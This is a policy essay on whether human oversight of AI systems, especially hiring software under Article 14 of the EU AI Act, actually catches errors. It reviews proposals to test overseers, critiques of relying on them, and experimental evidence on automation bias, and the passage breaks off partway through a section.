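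Sometimes there is no agreed right answer to compare the recruiter's decision with. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier discuss, a provider considers its hiring software fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The software selects four of ten men and three of ten women for interview, a ratio of 75%, so it fails the provider's test. But inviting one more woman would make the rates equal, and the employer may reasonably see no unfairness. EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on fixed ratios. If the recruiter accepted this list, nobody could easily tell whether she had deferred to the software or judged well.

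A strict rule could also make overseers reject too many correct outputs. The provider might even design the system to encourage this, since the Act mentions only the opposite error, over-relying on outputs. The employer and the people affected would suffer the consequences.

Laux and Ruschemeier want harmonised standards to refer to the current state of research on automation bias, so that companies have to keep up with the research. A standard could include a checklist of the bias's causes and remedies that psychologists have verified. Testing each oversight arrangement might be the "gold standard", but they doubt that legislators or standards bodies will demand it for every high-risk system.

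### Checklists and experiments

A checklist turns Article 14 into items that an auditor can tick. Langer and colleagues suggest items such as whether the overseer has had adequate training and whether the system has a stop button. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) offers more detailed questions for hiring software built on large language models, covering how often the employer monitors the software, whether recruiters can adjust rankings, and whether their disagreements feed into later updates.

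Checklists are cheap, suit many companies and reliably identify missing parts of an oversight system, but they are much worse at showing whether the existing parts work. Uber's risk team, for example, might well have passed a checklist. Adding items does not solve this problem, and Langer and colleagues note that the possible items are endless.

An experiment measures overseers' performance directly. Overseers work with the system for a set time while researchers count the errors they detect and check whether they override the right outputs. Researchers can also compare arrangements, for example by having some recruiters read each application before they see its score. The employer then learns what to change as well as whether it has a problem. But experiments need people trained to run them, and a result for one system or workplace may not hold for another. It is also unclear whether the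 employer should repeat the test after every software update or new hire.

Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment if the results are unclear. But useless oversight can clearly pass a checklist. It would be better to run an experiment when the potential harm is serious or when a reviewer almost never disagrees with the system. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the UK regulator similarly wanted organisations' monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the AI and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs.

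Some tests are also cheaper than a full experiment. The ICO's *Human review*, part of the regulator's audit toolkit, lists "mystery shopping" as an option, in which an organisation deliberately supplies misleading information to check that reviewers' input is meaningful. The name suggests that reviewers would not know which cases were tests, which would make the results more realistic than those from the forced-error mode that Spain's AI agency recommends for training.

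Testing the reviewer is not enough, because she cannot correct errors that the software never refers to her. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a small study of AI in public services, makes this point about systems that select which outputs a human reviews, though it did not test any reviewers. If hiring software refers only half of its mistaken rejections to a recruiter and she catches 60% of those, the employer catches 30% of all mistaken rejections.

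### How many planted errors a test needs

Suppose an authority wants to distinguish a recruiter who catches 30% of the software's errors, as in the invented example, from one who catches 60%. The employer plants errors by hiding some well-qualified applicants among the rejections, and sets a pass mark roughly halfway between the two expected scores. The table shows how often chance alone would give the wrong result, assuming that all the planted errors are equally hard to spot and that catching one does not affect the chance of catching another.

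| Planted errors | Catches needed to pass | Chance that the 30% recruiter passes | Chance that the 60% recruiter fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 15% | 17% |
| 20 | 10 | 5% | 13% |
| 30 | 14 | 4% | 5% |

A test with ten planted errors would misjudge either recruiter about one time in six, while 30 errors would be enough for most purposes. Telling 30% from 40% about as reliably would take around 240 errors, because a gap one third the size needs roughly nine times as many.

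In the example, 5% of the software's rejections are wrong. If errors were equally rare in the test, the recruiter would have to check 600 rejected applications to see 30 errors. At 18 seconds each, that takes three hours, half the time she has for a week's applications. The employer could instead give her 60 applications, 30 of them wrongly rejected, which would take 18 minutes. But a recruiter who finds mistakes in half the files will soon start looking for them.

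The 570 correct rejections in the longer test matter too, because a recruiter could catch every error by restoring everybody, which would make her review useless. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as *signal detection*, the task of telling real problems from harmless variation, which means counting false alarms as well as catches. If the recruiter in the example wrongly restored 5% of the 950 people the software had correctly rejected, she would wrongly restore about 48 people, about three times as many as the 15 she correctly restores.

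The choice of planted errors can affect a test's result as much as their number. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers, not people. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions of information from the paper. A recruiter may likewise spot a wrong date more easily than a qualification missing from the software's summary. Litvak did not measure false alarms and does not know how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers. An employer would have the same difficulty, since it rarely knows which good applicants its software tends to reject.

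### Records that show a person could intervene

A test measures how well an overseer performs in general, but a rejected applicant wants to know about one decision. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) examines what a record must contain to establish a fact about a particular event, such as whether a human could have intervened. The paper is about AI agents, which choose their own sequence of actions, but its argument applies equally to hiring software.

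An ordinary log might record that the software sent a rejection at six o'clock and had permission to do so. Janssen argues that such a log cannot establish whether anyone could have stopped the rejection, however well the company protects it from tampering. The record must also show that a person had the authority to intervene at that point and enough time to do so. The employer would therefore need to record who could change the ranking, when that person received it and when the rejections went out.

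Such a record would expose software that ranked the applicants at 5.59 and rejected them a minute later. It would be less conclusive about the 18 seconds, because Janssen does not specify how long a usable period is.

Janssen claims only that this information is necessary. A company can falsify a record, and even a complete record may describe an overseer who had plenty of time but was incompetent. The argument does not cover fairness or discrimination, because these concern patterns across many decisions. Janssen plans to give three groups of experts different kinds of records about the same cases and compare their answers, but reported no results in July 2026.

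Keeping records can also change how overseers behave. Sterz and colleagues point out that an overseer who must file a report after each override may leave errors uncorrected. Also asking her for a short reason when she accepts an output would reduce that incentive but take more of her time.

Bauer (2026), who runs a compliance firm, argues in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that authorities can observe procedures such as training but not the ability to override a system well. Bauer proposes that providers instead demonstrate this ability by contract, promising to pay the client if oversight fails. Such a promise would cost a bad provider more than a good one. The payment would have to exceed the client's loss, because clients cannot prove every failure. If they can prove half, the payment must be twice the loss to compensate them fully on average, and some courts would refuse to enforce that.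 Bauer supports the proposal with a mathematical model but gives no evidence that such promises work. A rejected job applicant would also gain little, because the promise is made to the employer.

### Cost, realism and gaming

Many supporters of testing accept that it could cost too much. Langer and colleagues want to avoid placing an undue burden on companies, and a small employer is unlikely to have anyone who can design an experiment. The software company could run one large test and spread the cost over its customers. But the result would be weak evidence about a recruiter who works twice as fast as the people tested, so the company would need to test several workloads and tell employers which ones the results cover.

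The laboratory results may also not hold in the workplace. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, criticises research on oversight for relying mostly on artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. Researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI in their ordinary work. Participants in a laboratory study may concentrate harder because someone is watching, or do worse than professionals because they lack experience. Hiding test cases in normal work would avoid much of this problem, but the employer would have to remove them before they affected a real applicant.

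Companies can also game any fixed measure. A company can plant easy errors or send its best recruiter to take the test. If an authority looked only at how often reviewers disagree with the software, a reviewer could satisfy it by overturning decisions at random. An independent body could set the errors, keep them secret and change them regularly, though this would add to the cost.

These objections are stronger against a universal pass mark than against a duty to test. For the riskiest uses, a law could require deployers to measure and report how many errors their overseers catch and how many correct outputs they wrongly change, without requiring them to meet a set standard. Regulators would still have to decide what level is acceptable. But an employer that had reported that its overseers catch 30% of errors would find it much harder to argue that 18 seconds per application was enough.

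## The case against relying on human oversight

Proposals to prescribe and test oversight assume that overseers with enough time, information and authority could do the job well. Some critics doubt this. They also argue that a legal duty to have an overseer can cause harm even when everyone complies, because it reassures people about systems that should not be used.

### Green's survey of 41 policies

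A widely cited version of this argument comes from Ben Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings on how people should oversee government algorithms, and sorted them by their main demand:

- 20 restrict "solely" automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does;
- 14 emphasise that a person keeps discretion over the decision, as Canada's directive does;
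- 7 call for "meaningful" human input, as the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act did.

Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision. The AI Act's term also covers watching a system over several weeks.

Ten of the 41 documents concern disputed American tools that score criminal defendants or families suspected of child neglect, so the proportions are weak evidence about laws in general. Green's more important finding is that the documents rarely cite evidence that oversight works. When they do cite research on how people use algorithms, they usually do so to warn that people rely on algorithms too much.

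### Can people do what the laws ask?

Green thinks all three approaches fail. Restrictions on solely automated decisions do not cover many of the most controversial uses, because a judge or social worker already makes the final decision. These restrictions also encourage token human review. A right to human intervention after a decision helps only the people who ask for it.

Giving the person real discretion does not help much either, in his view, because research suggests that people often follow an algorithm when it is wrong and overrule it when it is right. He finds that "meaningful" oversight usually means that the overseer can overrule the system, understands it and considers all the relevant information. He objects that people with the power to overrule often use it badly, that explanations can increase trust in wrong outputs, and that automation bias persists after training.

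The six laws compared earlier mostly agree on training, authority and information as conditions for human oversight. If Green is right, these conditions do little by themselves.

Part of his argument does not depend on any particular experiment. An organisation typically adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to check its predictions. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation". If hiring software ranks applicants better than a recruiter does, the recruiter's corrections will tend to make the ranking worse, unless she has information that the software lacks.

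That exception matters because overseers often have information that the software lacks. A recruiter may have read a covering letter that the software never received, or learned facts in an interview that no score contains. The argument is therefore weaker when overseers have their own information than when they see only the software's output.

Green also mentions an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and experiments in which people did better after forming their own preliminary view. His evidence supports his proposed default of assuming that oversight is ineffective until somebody shows otherwise, but it does not show that oversight must fail.

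### How an overseer can make a flawed system acceptable

Green argues that if oversight does not work, requiring it does harm by giving a false sense of security. His main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 ruling in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let sentencing judges consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court worried about errors and bias, so it required warnings to accompany the score and relied on judges' discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score.

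Green considers this circular. A score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and those changes raise the concerns that discretion was supposed to settle. In his view, an agency that trusts an algorithm only if people frequently overrule it should improve the algorithm or stop using it. In the invented hiring example, the recruiter's check reduced wrongful rejections from 50 to 35. Software that made 30% fewer of these mistakes would have achieved the same result without the check, but an employer that can point to a recruiter has less reason to demand better software.

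Green also argues that oversight shifts blame from the companies and officials behind a system to the people who use it. Police in Detroit arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system blamed its users. The police chief said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible than the investigators because they decided to use such a system.

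This part of the argument is harder to prove. Green's examples show that officials cited human discretion to defend a system, but not that they would have rejected the system without that discretion. A police force with no human overseer might have bought the same software and defended it another way.

He adds that even perfect oversight would not make every system acceptable. A person who corrected every false match would not address objections to the surveillance itself, and might make those objections harder to argue.

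### Green's alternative

Green proposes *institutional oversight*, under which an agency must justify a high-stakes system before using it. He does not want to ban all algorithms or let them run without a human.

The agency would first write a report on whether the algorithm should be used in the decision. Some uses would be prohibited outright, and Green suggests police facial recognition as one. For the rest, the answer would depend on how much the decision calls for individual judgment and how trustworthy the algorithm proves in tests.

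| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used where research shows a benefit |

If people and the algorithm will work together, the report would have to include evidence that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests laboratory experiments with members of the public, then with the professionals who will use the system, followed by monitoring once it is running. The agency would then publish the report, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. He points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018.

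The AI Act bans some uses of AI outright, and Article 27 requires many public deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights. But a city council that ranks job applicants with AI does not have to show that its recruiters can catch the software's errors, and nobody outside the council has to approve its assessment.

Private employers could adopt the testing more easily than the public approval, since no elected body votes on a company's hiring software. The nearest equivalent to public approval might be a collective agreement with workers, which the Act allows member states to encourage. Approval by voters or workers would make clear who chose a system, but it would not guarantee that the system was good.

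### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) examines what happens to the overseer after an accident. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A *moral crumple zone* is a person who absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who built it.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots raised the aircraft's nose when they needed to lower it. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' mistakes, but Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft. Elish also blames the certification rules. Under these rules, an autopilot works correctly as long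 as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when a handover goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed.

Article 14 carries a similar risk. A provider complies if a competent recruiter could have overridden the ranking, so a bad result may look like the recruiter's failure even if her employer gave her only 18 seconds to review each application.

Elish's article opens with a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian correctly, and the car's own automatic braking did not operate while Uber's software was driving. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Wamsley's *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car* reports that a prosecutor later decided the company was not criminally liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment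 and received three years' supervised probation, according to Reuters' *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023). She may have been looking at her phone, so she may have been partly to blame. But only she, and not Uber, faced a criminal penalty, although Uber had designed a job that required long periods of attention with little to do.

Human operators are not always blamed when an automated system fails. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians had no way to see the malfunction, and that the public learned of it only after months of investigation. She expects operators to become "moral crumple zones", blamed for failures they had little control over, mainly after sudden, well-publicised accidents.

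The recruiter is less exposed than the driver was, because a wrongly rejected job application is neither sudden nor public, and the AI Act's fines apply to organisations rather than to individual overseers. She could still lose her job if a manager answers a complaint by pointing out that she had the authority to overrule the software.

### Humanwashing

Companies can also use human oversight as advertising. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates how environmentally friendly it is. The paper defines humanwashing as language that presents a system as favorably as possible without disclosing its drawbacks.

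They object partly to the metaphor of a human "in the loop". A remotely controlled robot involves a real loop, because its sensors send information to a person, who sends instructions back. In everyday speech, however, someone "in the loop" is merely kept informed. A company can use the phrase in this weaker sense and let customers assume the stronger one. For example, an employer could say that a recruiter is in the loop because she receives a weekly summary of rejections, even though she makes none of the decisions.

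Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the human in the loop is supposed to have and whether any evidence shows that they have it. They do not measure how common humanwashing is, but they plan surveys and workplace studies of what people in this role do. Avoiding the phrase "human in the loop" would not solve the problem. Article 14 does not use it, but a provider could make equally empty claims of "effective human oversight".

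### AI agents and Article 14

These objections are more serious for AI agents, which pursue a goal through many steps and use other software along the way. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes recruitment agents that screen CVs, rank candidates, book interviews and draft rejection emails, and classes them as high-risk. Many other agents are not high-risk, so Article 14 does not apply to them.

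Suppose the employer in the invented example replaces its ranking software with an agent that takes ten steps for each of the 1,200 weekly applicants. In her six hours, the recruiter would have 1.8 seconds to review each step. If she approved only the last step, she would again have 18 seconds per applicant, but she would no longer see how the agent reached its result.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI agents makes people worse at it. People who receive one approval request after another stop reading the requests closely, and those who leave a task to an agent gradually lose the skill they need to check it. Some of the evidence comes from users' own accounts and from research on older kinds of automation, so the long-term effect of agents is still uncertain. Mitchell and colleagues want to keep oversight, but they would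 add deliberate pauses to the software, rotate overseers, and give them practice that preserves their skills.

Article 14's list of abilities for overseers suits systems with a clear output, which makes it hard to apply to agents. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the list assumes an overseer can follow what the system is doing as it happens, and that stopping or reversing it is technically possible. Agents may work too fast for anyone to follow, and a stop button doesn't help an overseer who can't tell when to press it. Some actions also can't be reversed, such as sending an email that the recipient has already read.

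An agent's mistakes may also lie in the overall pattern of its actions. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic let its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to staff who asked for them, and lost money by the end of the month. A supervisor who approved each sale separately could easily have missed the trend. Agents are far more capable now, but an overseer can still approve a series of steps that each look reasonable and together produce a bad result.

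An authority could treat "as appropriate and proportionate" as permission for looser control over agents, or it could decide that a high-risk agent that nobody can oversee effectively may not go on the market. Nannini and colleagues take the stricter view of high-risk agents whose behaviour changes over time in untraceable ways, concluding that these agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. They noted that the Commission's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents as of early 2026.

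Gardhouse and colleagues also criticise how little the Act requires of deployers, who are closest to what an agent does. They argue that deployers need not carry out the oversight measures that providers specify. That seems to go too far, because deployers must follow the provider's instructions, which must describe those measures. But if the instructions are vague, deployers are left with only their general duties under Article 26. Data protection law requires more. According to Nannini and colleagues, the Dutch regulator warned in February 2026 that organisations remain fully accountable for the data protection risks of the agents they use.

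### Setting limits before the agent acts

One proposed remedy is for the overseer to do much of the work before the agent starts. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, accept that a person cannot review every step without defeating the purpose of using an agent. They propose that the overseer first set out what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which considerations it must respect, and when it must hand a case to a person. The agent then works within those limits, and the overseer later inspects what it did and revises the limits.

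A recruiter might allow a hiring agent to book interviews but not to send rejections. She might tell it to disregard career breaks and to send her any application with a foreign qualification it does not recognise. Each week she would look for patterns, such as a fall in the share of older applicants who get interviews. During the week she would step in mainly on cases the agent had referred to her.

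Baum and colleagues argue that this is compatible with Article 14. The deployer would set the limits as part of its duties under Article 26, and the provider would have to build an agent that follows them and leaves a readable record. They leave open whether writing such limits could count as a substantial modification, which would make the deployer a provider, with all of a provider's duties.

Data protection law is a bigger obstacle. If the agent rejected applicants within limits the recruiter set a month earlier, those decisions would very probably still count as solely automated under the UK regulator's draft guidance.

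The method also requires the recruiter to anticipate what will matter, and she may notice a missing rule only after the agent has treated people badly. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that the limits and inspection records could become a show of control, produced for regulators and otherwise ignored. They think their framework would make this easier to recognise but would not prevent it.

Baum and colleagues' account of responsibility is a useful response to Elish. The person who sets an agent's limits must answer for harm within the scope of her role even if she did nothing wrong, but having to explain a decision is different from deserving blame for it. If the agent ignored reasonable limits, the provider must answer as well. However, the account covers a single human principal, and they have not yet extended it to institutions, which most deployers under the AI Act are.

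They also doubt that current agents meet the conditions for this kind of oversight, and they recommend postponing the use of high-risk agents that do not. Green, for different reasons, also wants an organisation to show that oversight can work before relying on it.

### Replies to the objection

Defenders of the AI Act can reply that it does not rely on human oversight alone. High-risk systems must also meet other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy, whether or not a person checks their results. For high-risk systems in the EU, this answers much of Green's complaint that a human overseer serves as an excuse for a flawed algorithm.

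It does not answer his claim that overseers perform badly, and only limits the damage when they do. It also does not defend Article 22 of the GDPR, California's regulations or South Korea's guidelines, which do allow a human to take the place of other safeguards.

Another reply is that a named person is valuable even if she catches few errors. A rejected applicant needs someone who can hear the complaint, give reasons and change the result. Baum and colleagues argue that people harmed by a decision are entitled to an answer even when nobody can reconstruct exactly how the system reached that decision. This is a good reason to require a responsible person, but it does not show that Article 14 achieves its stated purpose of preventing or minimising risks. An employer should not be able to count a complaints contact as a safeguard against wrongful rejections.

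The reply also fails if the law holds the wrong person responsible. The recruiter can explain why she left an applicant's rejection in place, but the manager who gave her 18 seconds should have to explain the time limit. Otherwise the recruiter becomes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for a failure she had little control over.

Finally, removing the human could also do harm. In the invented example, the 15 applicants whom the recruiter restored would lose their interviews. Rules applied by a machine can also miss circumstances that nobody foresaw, and testing cannot cover everything an agent might do. These objections fully answer anyone who would simply abolish human oversight, which Green also opposes. They have little force against his actual proposal, which asks organisations to prove that oversight works before they rely on it. Their force also varies with the task.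 Green thinks too much human involvement could make decisions worse when they need little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests.

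## Evidence on whether human overseers catch errors

The arguments for open wording, for testing and against relying on oversight all depend partly on whether people with training, authority and information correct a system's mistakes, and whether some working conditions help them do it better. This is hard to measure in ordinary work because nobody has a list of the mistakes. Most of the evidence therefore comes from experiments in which researchers know, or decide, which outputs are wrong.

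### Hiring and lending professionals in Italy and Germany

One of the largest experiments comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan.

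The applicants were 528 members of the public who had added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they could repay borrowed money or keep it. The professionals earned more if they hired someone who had solved many sums, or lent to someone who had repaid a lot. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants, described by gender, age, nationality, education, income and an interview score.

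The researchers randomly divided the professionals into three groups. One had no AI, one used a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and one used a "generic" system that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade. These overseers therefore had much of what Article 14 of the AI Act requires, including information about the system and complete freedom to disagree with it.

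The professionals overseeing the AI systems did not prevent discrimination. Professionals working without AI had tended to favour women. That tendency disappeared with the fair system and turned into discrimination against women with the generic system, which also led to discrimination against Italians. The professionals' stated preferences about gender and nationality affected their choices about as much with either system as without AI.

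The professionals often rejected the systems' advice. Even when the system graded one applicant much higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and they followed the fair system no more often than the generic one. Most would have earned more by following either system every time. The advice they rejected was not mainly the bad advice, so an authority that treated frequent disagreement as a sign of good oversight would have been misled.

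The payment scheme rewarded picking good performers but not treating people fairly, which limits what the experiment can prove. But real recruiters face a similar mix of incentives. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They also wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the study, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

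### When reviewers copy the bias

Participants in a second hiring experiment agreed much more closely with the software. For *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) recruited 528 people in the United States through an online platform and gave each of them four minutes to read five CVs and pick three candidates to interview. Two candidates were white, two were Asian, Black or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unsuitable, which let the researchers discard choices by people who weren't paying attention.

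The recommendations came from simulated AI with different degrees of racial bias. The table shows the results for well-paid jobs. A choice "favours" white candidates if it includes more white than non-white people.

| Recommendations | Share of recommendations favouring white candidates | Share of people's choices favouring white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
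| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards non-white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards non-white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced the AI's moderate bias almost exactly and corrected only about a tenth of its severe bias. Even those who rated the recommendations as poor often followed them. The lead author told the University of Washington that people accepted the AI's biases "unless bias is obvious".

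However, the design made the bias very hard to see. Because the four candidates were equally good, no single recommendation was wrong, and participants lost nothing by following the software. Only someone comparing many decisions could have noticed the pattern. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that case-by-case review misses discrimination than that reviewers will accept an obviously bad candidate. The professionals in Italy and Germany had money at stake and could see a grade for each characteristic, which may be why they departed from the software's recommendations much more often.

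### Are people and AI better together?

Results from experiments on single systems vary so much that a selective reader could find support for almost any view. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average, to combine results from different tasks.

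People working with AI did better than people working alone, by 0.64 standard deviations on average, but worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone, by 0.23. That shortfall was slightly larger, 0.27, when the task was to choose between fixed options, which is what most legally required overseers do.

People and AI together did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, AI correctly classified 73% of hotel reviews as real or fake, people 55%, and the two together 69%. For photographs of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

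This gives some support to Bainbridge's "irony" of asking people to check a system that employers bought because it outperforms them, as does a 2024 trial with 50 doctors. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors who could consult a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, against 74% for those who could not, a difference that chance could explain. Yet the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

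The same pattern appears with generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 newer papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with generative AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments also tested the AI alone.

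Both reviews measure average performance, so neither settles whether oversight is worthwhile. Oversight under Article 14 is meant to prevent harm, not to raise average performance. A doctor who slightly lowers a system's average accuracy may still be well worth having if they stop one fatal dose.

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, the AI advised and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task. The newer review found better results where people and AI divided the work, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that other features of those experiments may explain this. If a recruiter judged covering letters while software checked qualifications, for example, hiring decisions might improve, but nobody would check the software's part.

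### Training and experience

Nearly all the laws compared earlier, or their guidance, call for a trained or competent overseer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial conducted in Pakistan in mid-2025 with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The course covered what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. Few employers are likely to offer recruiters a course that long.

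Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could choose to consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six suggestions. These doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The gap was probably larger on the cases with errors, since the other half had none. About 70% of the doctors in each group used the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician.

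The trial shows that a substantial course does not remove automation bias, but not whether the course reduced it, because every participant had taken the course. An older experiment, *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000), tested the effect of training specifically about automation bias on simulated flight tasks. The training made people less likely to follow a wrong instruction from the computer, but no better at noticing problems that the computer had failed to flag. A recruiter with similar training might question more rejections but still miss discrimination that no alert pointed out.

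Professional experience also helps only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the right rating.

| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
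|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still erred in more than half of those cases. All the radiologists could see the image themselves. In Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment, previous hiring experience made no detectable difference, although most participants had little or none.

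Taking a short test of unconscious associations between race and social status before seeing the CVs seemed to affect some participants' hiring choices. Their selection of candidates who did not fit the usual stereotypes rose by up to 13%. The overall effect was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was, so the result justifies testing such exercises further but not yet requiring them.

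### Warnings

The professionals in Italy and Germany who used the generic system were warned that it could lead them to discriminate by gender and nationality, but they still discriminated. Every user of that system received the warning, so the study does not show how they would have behaved without it.

A warning about a particular output may work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, again with serious errors in three. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a red, amber or green accuracy rating generated by three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9 points for the true effect.

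The trial supports Laux and Ruschemeier's view that providers should do more than tell people about automation bias. Hiring software could do the equivalent by marking the rankings on which several models disagree, so that the recruiter focuses on those. But the cues can only help with errors that the other models don't share. If all the models score foreign qualifications too low, the light will be green and the recruiter may trust a bad ranking more than she would have without it. The trial also tested the two cues together, so their separate effects are unknown.

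### Explanations

Explanations seem an obvious way to help overseers interpret a system's output, as Article 14 requires, but the evidence is mixed.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases. Some worked alone. The others saw a diagnosis from GPT-4 in one of three forms: with little or no explanation, as a list of the five most likely diagnoses with brief reasons, or with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those working alone. The other two formats did not clearly improve accuracy.

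Although radiologists made better diagnoses when they saw GPT-4's reasoning, it did not visibly help them reject its wrong ones. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis in 30.4% of cases. Among those who saw the diagnosis with little explanation, the figure was 25.0% or 30.6%, depending on whether that explanation was correct. Part of the overall benefit may have arisen because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases) than when it did not (75%). Spitzer and colleagues still found an advantage after adjusting for this difference, but it disappeared when they looked only at cases in which the model was equally right or wrong in every format.

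The list of five diagnoses did the most harm, even though doctors use such lists to keep alternatives in mind. Radiologists who saw it repeated a wrong first suggestion in 63% to 80% of cases. A legal duty to explain outputs could therefore lead a provider to choose a format that makes oversight worse, unless the provider tests the format on people first.

The broader reviews do not settle whether explanations help people catch an AI's errors. The 2024 review found that explanations made no significant difference. The 2026 review found that people gained more from AI that provided explanations, but it measured the gain against people working alone, not against the AI, so it does not show that people caught more of the AI's errors.

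### Workload, order of judgment and a second reviewer

The experiments above set time limits but did not vary them. In the hiring experiment, people had four minutes to review five CVs, or about one minute for each serious candidate, a limit the researchers chose to resemble real recruitment. These results therefore do not show how many more errors the recruiter in the invented example would catch if she had two minutes instead of 18 seconds.

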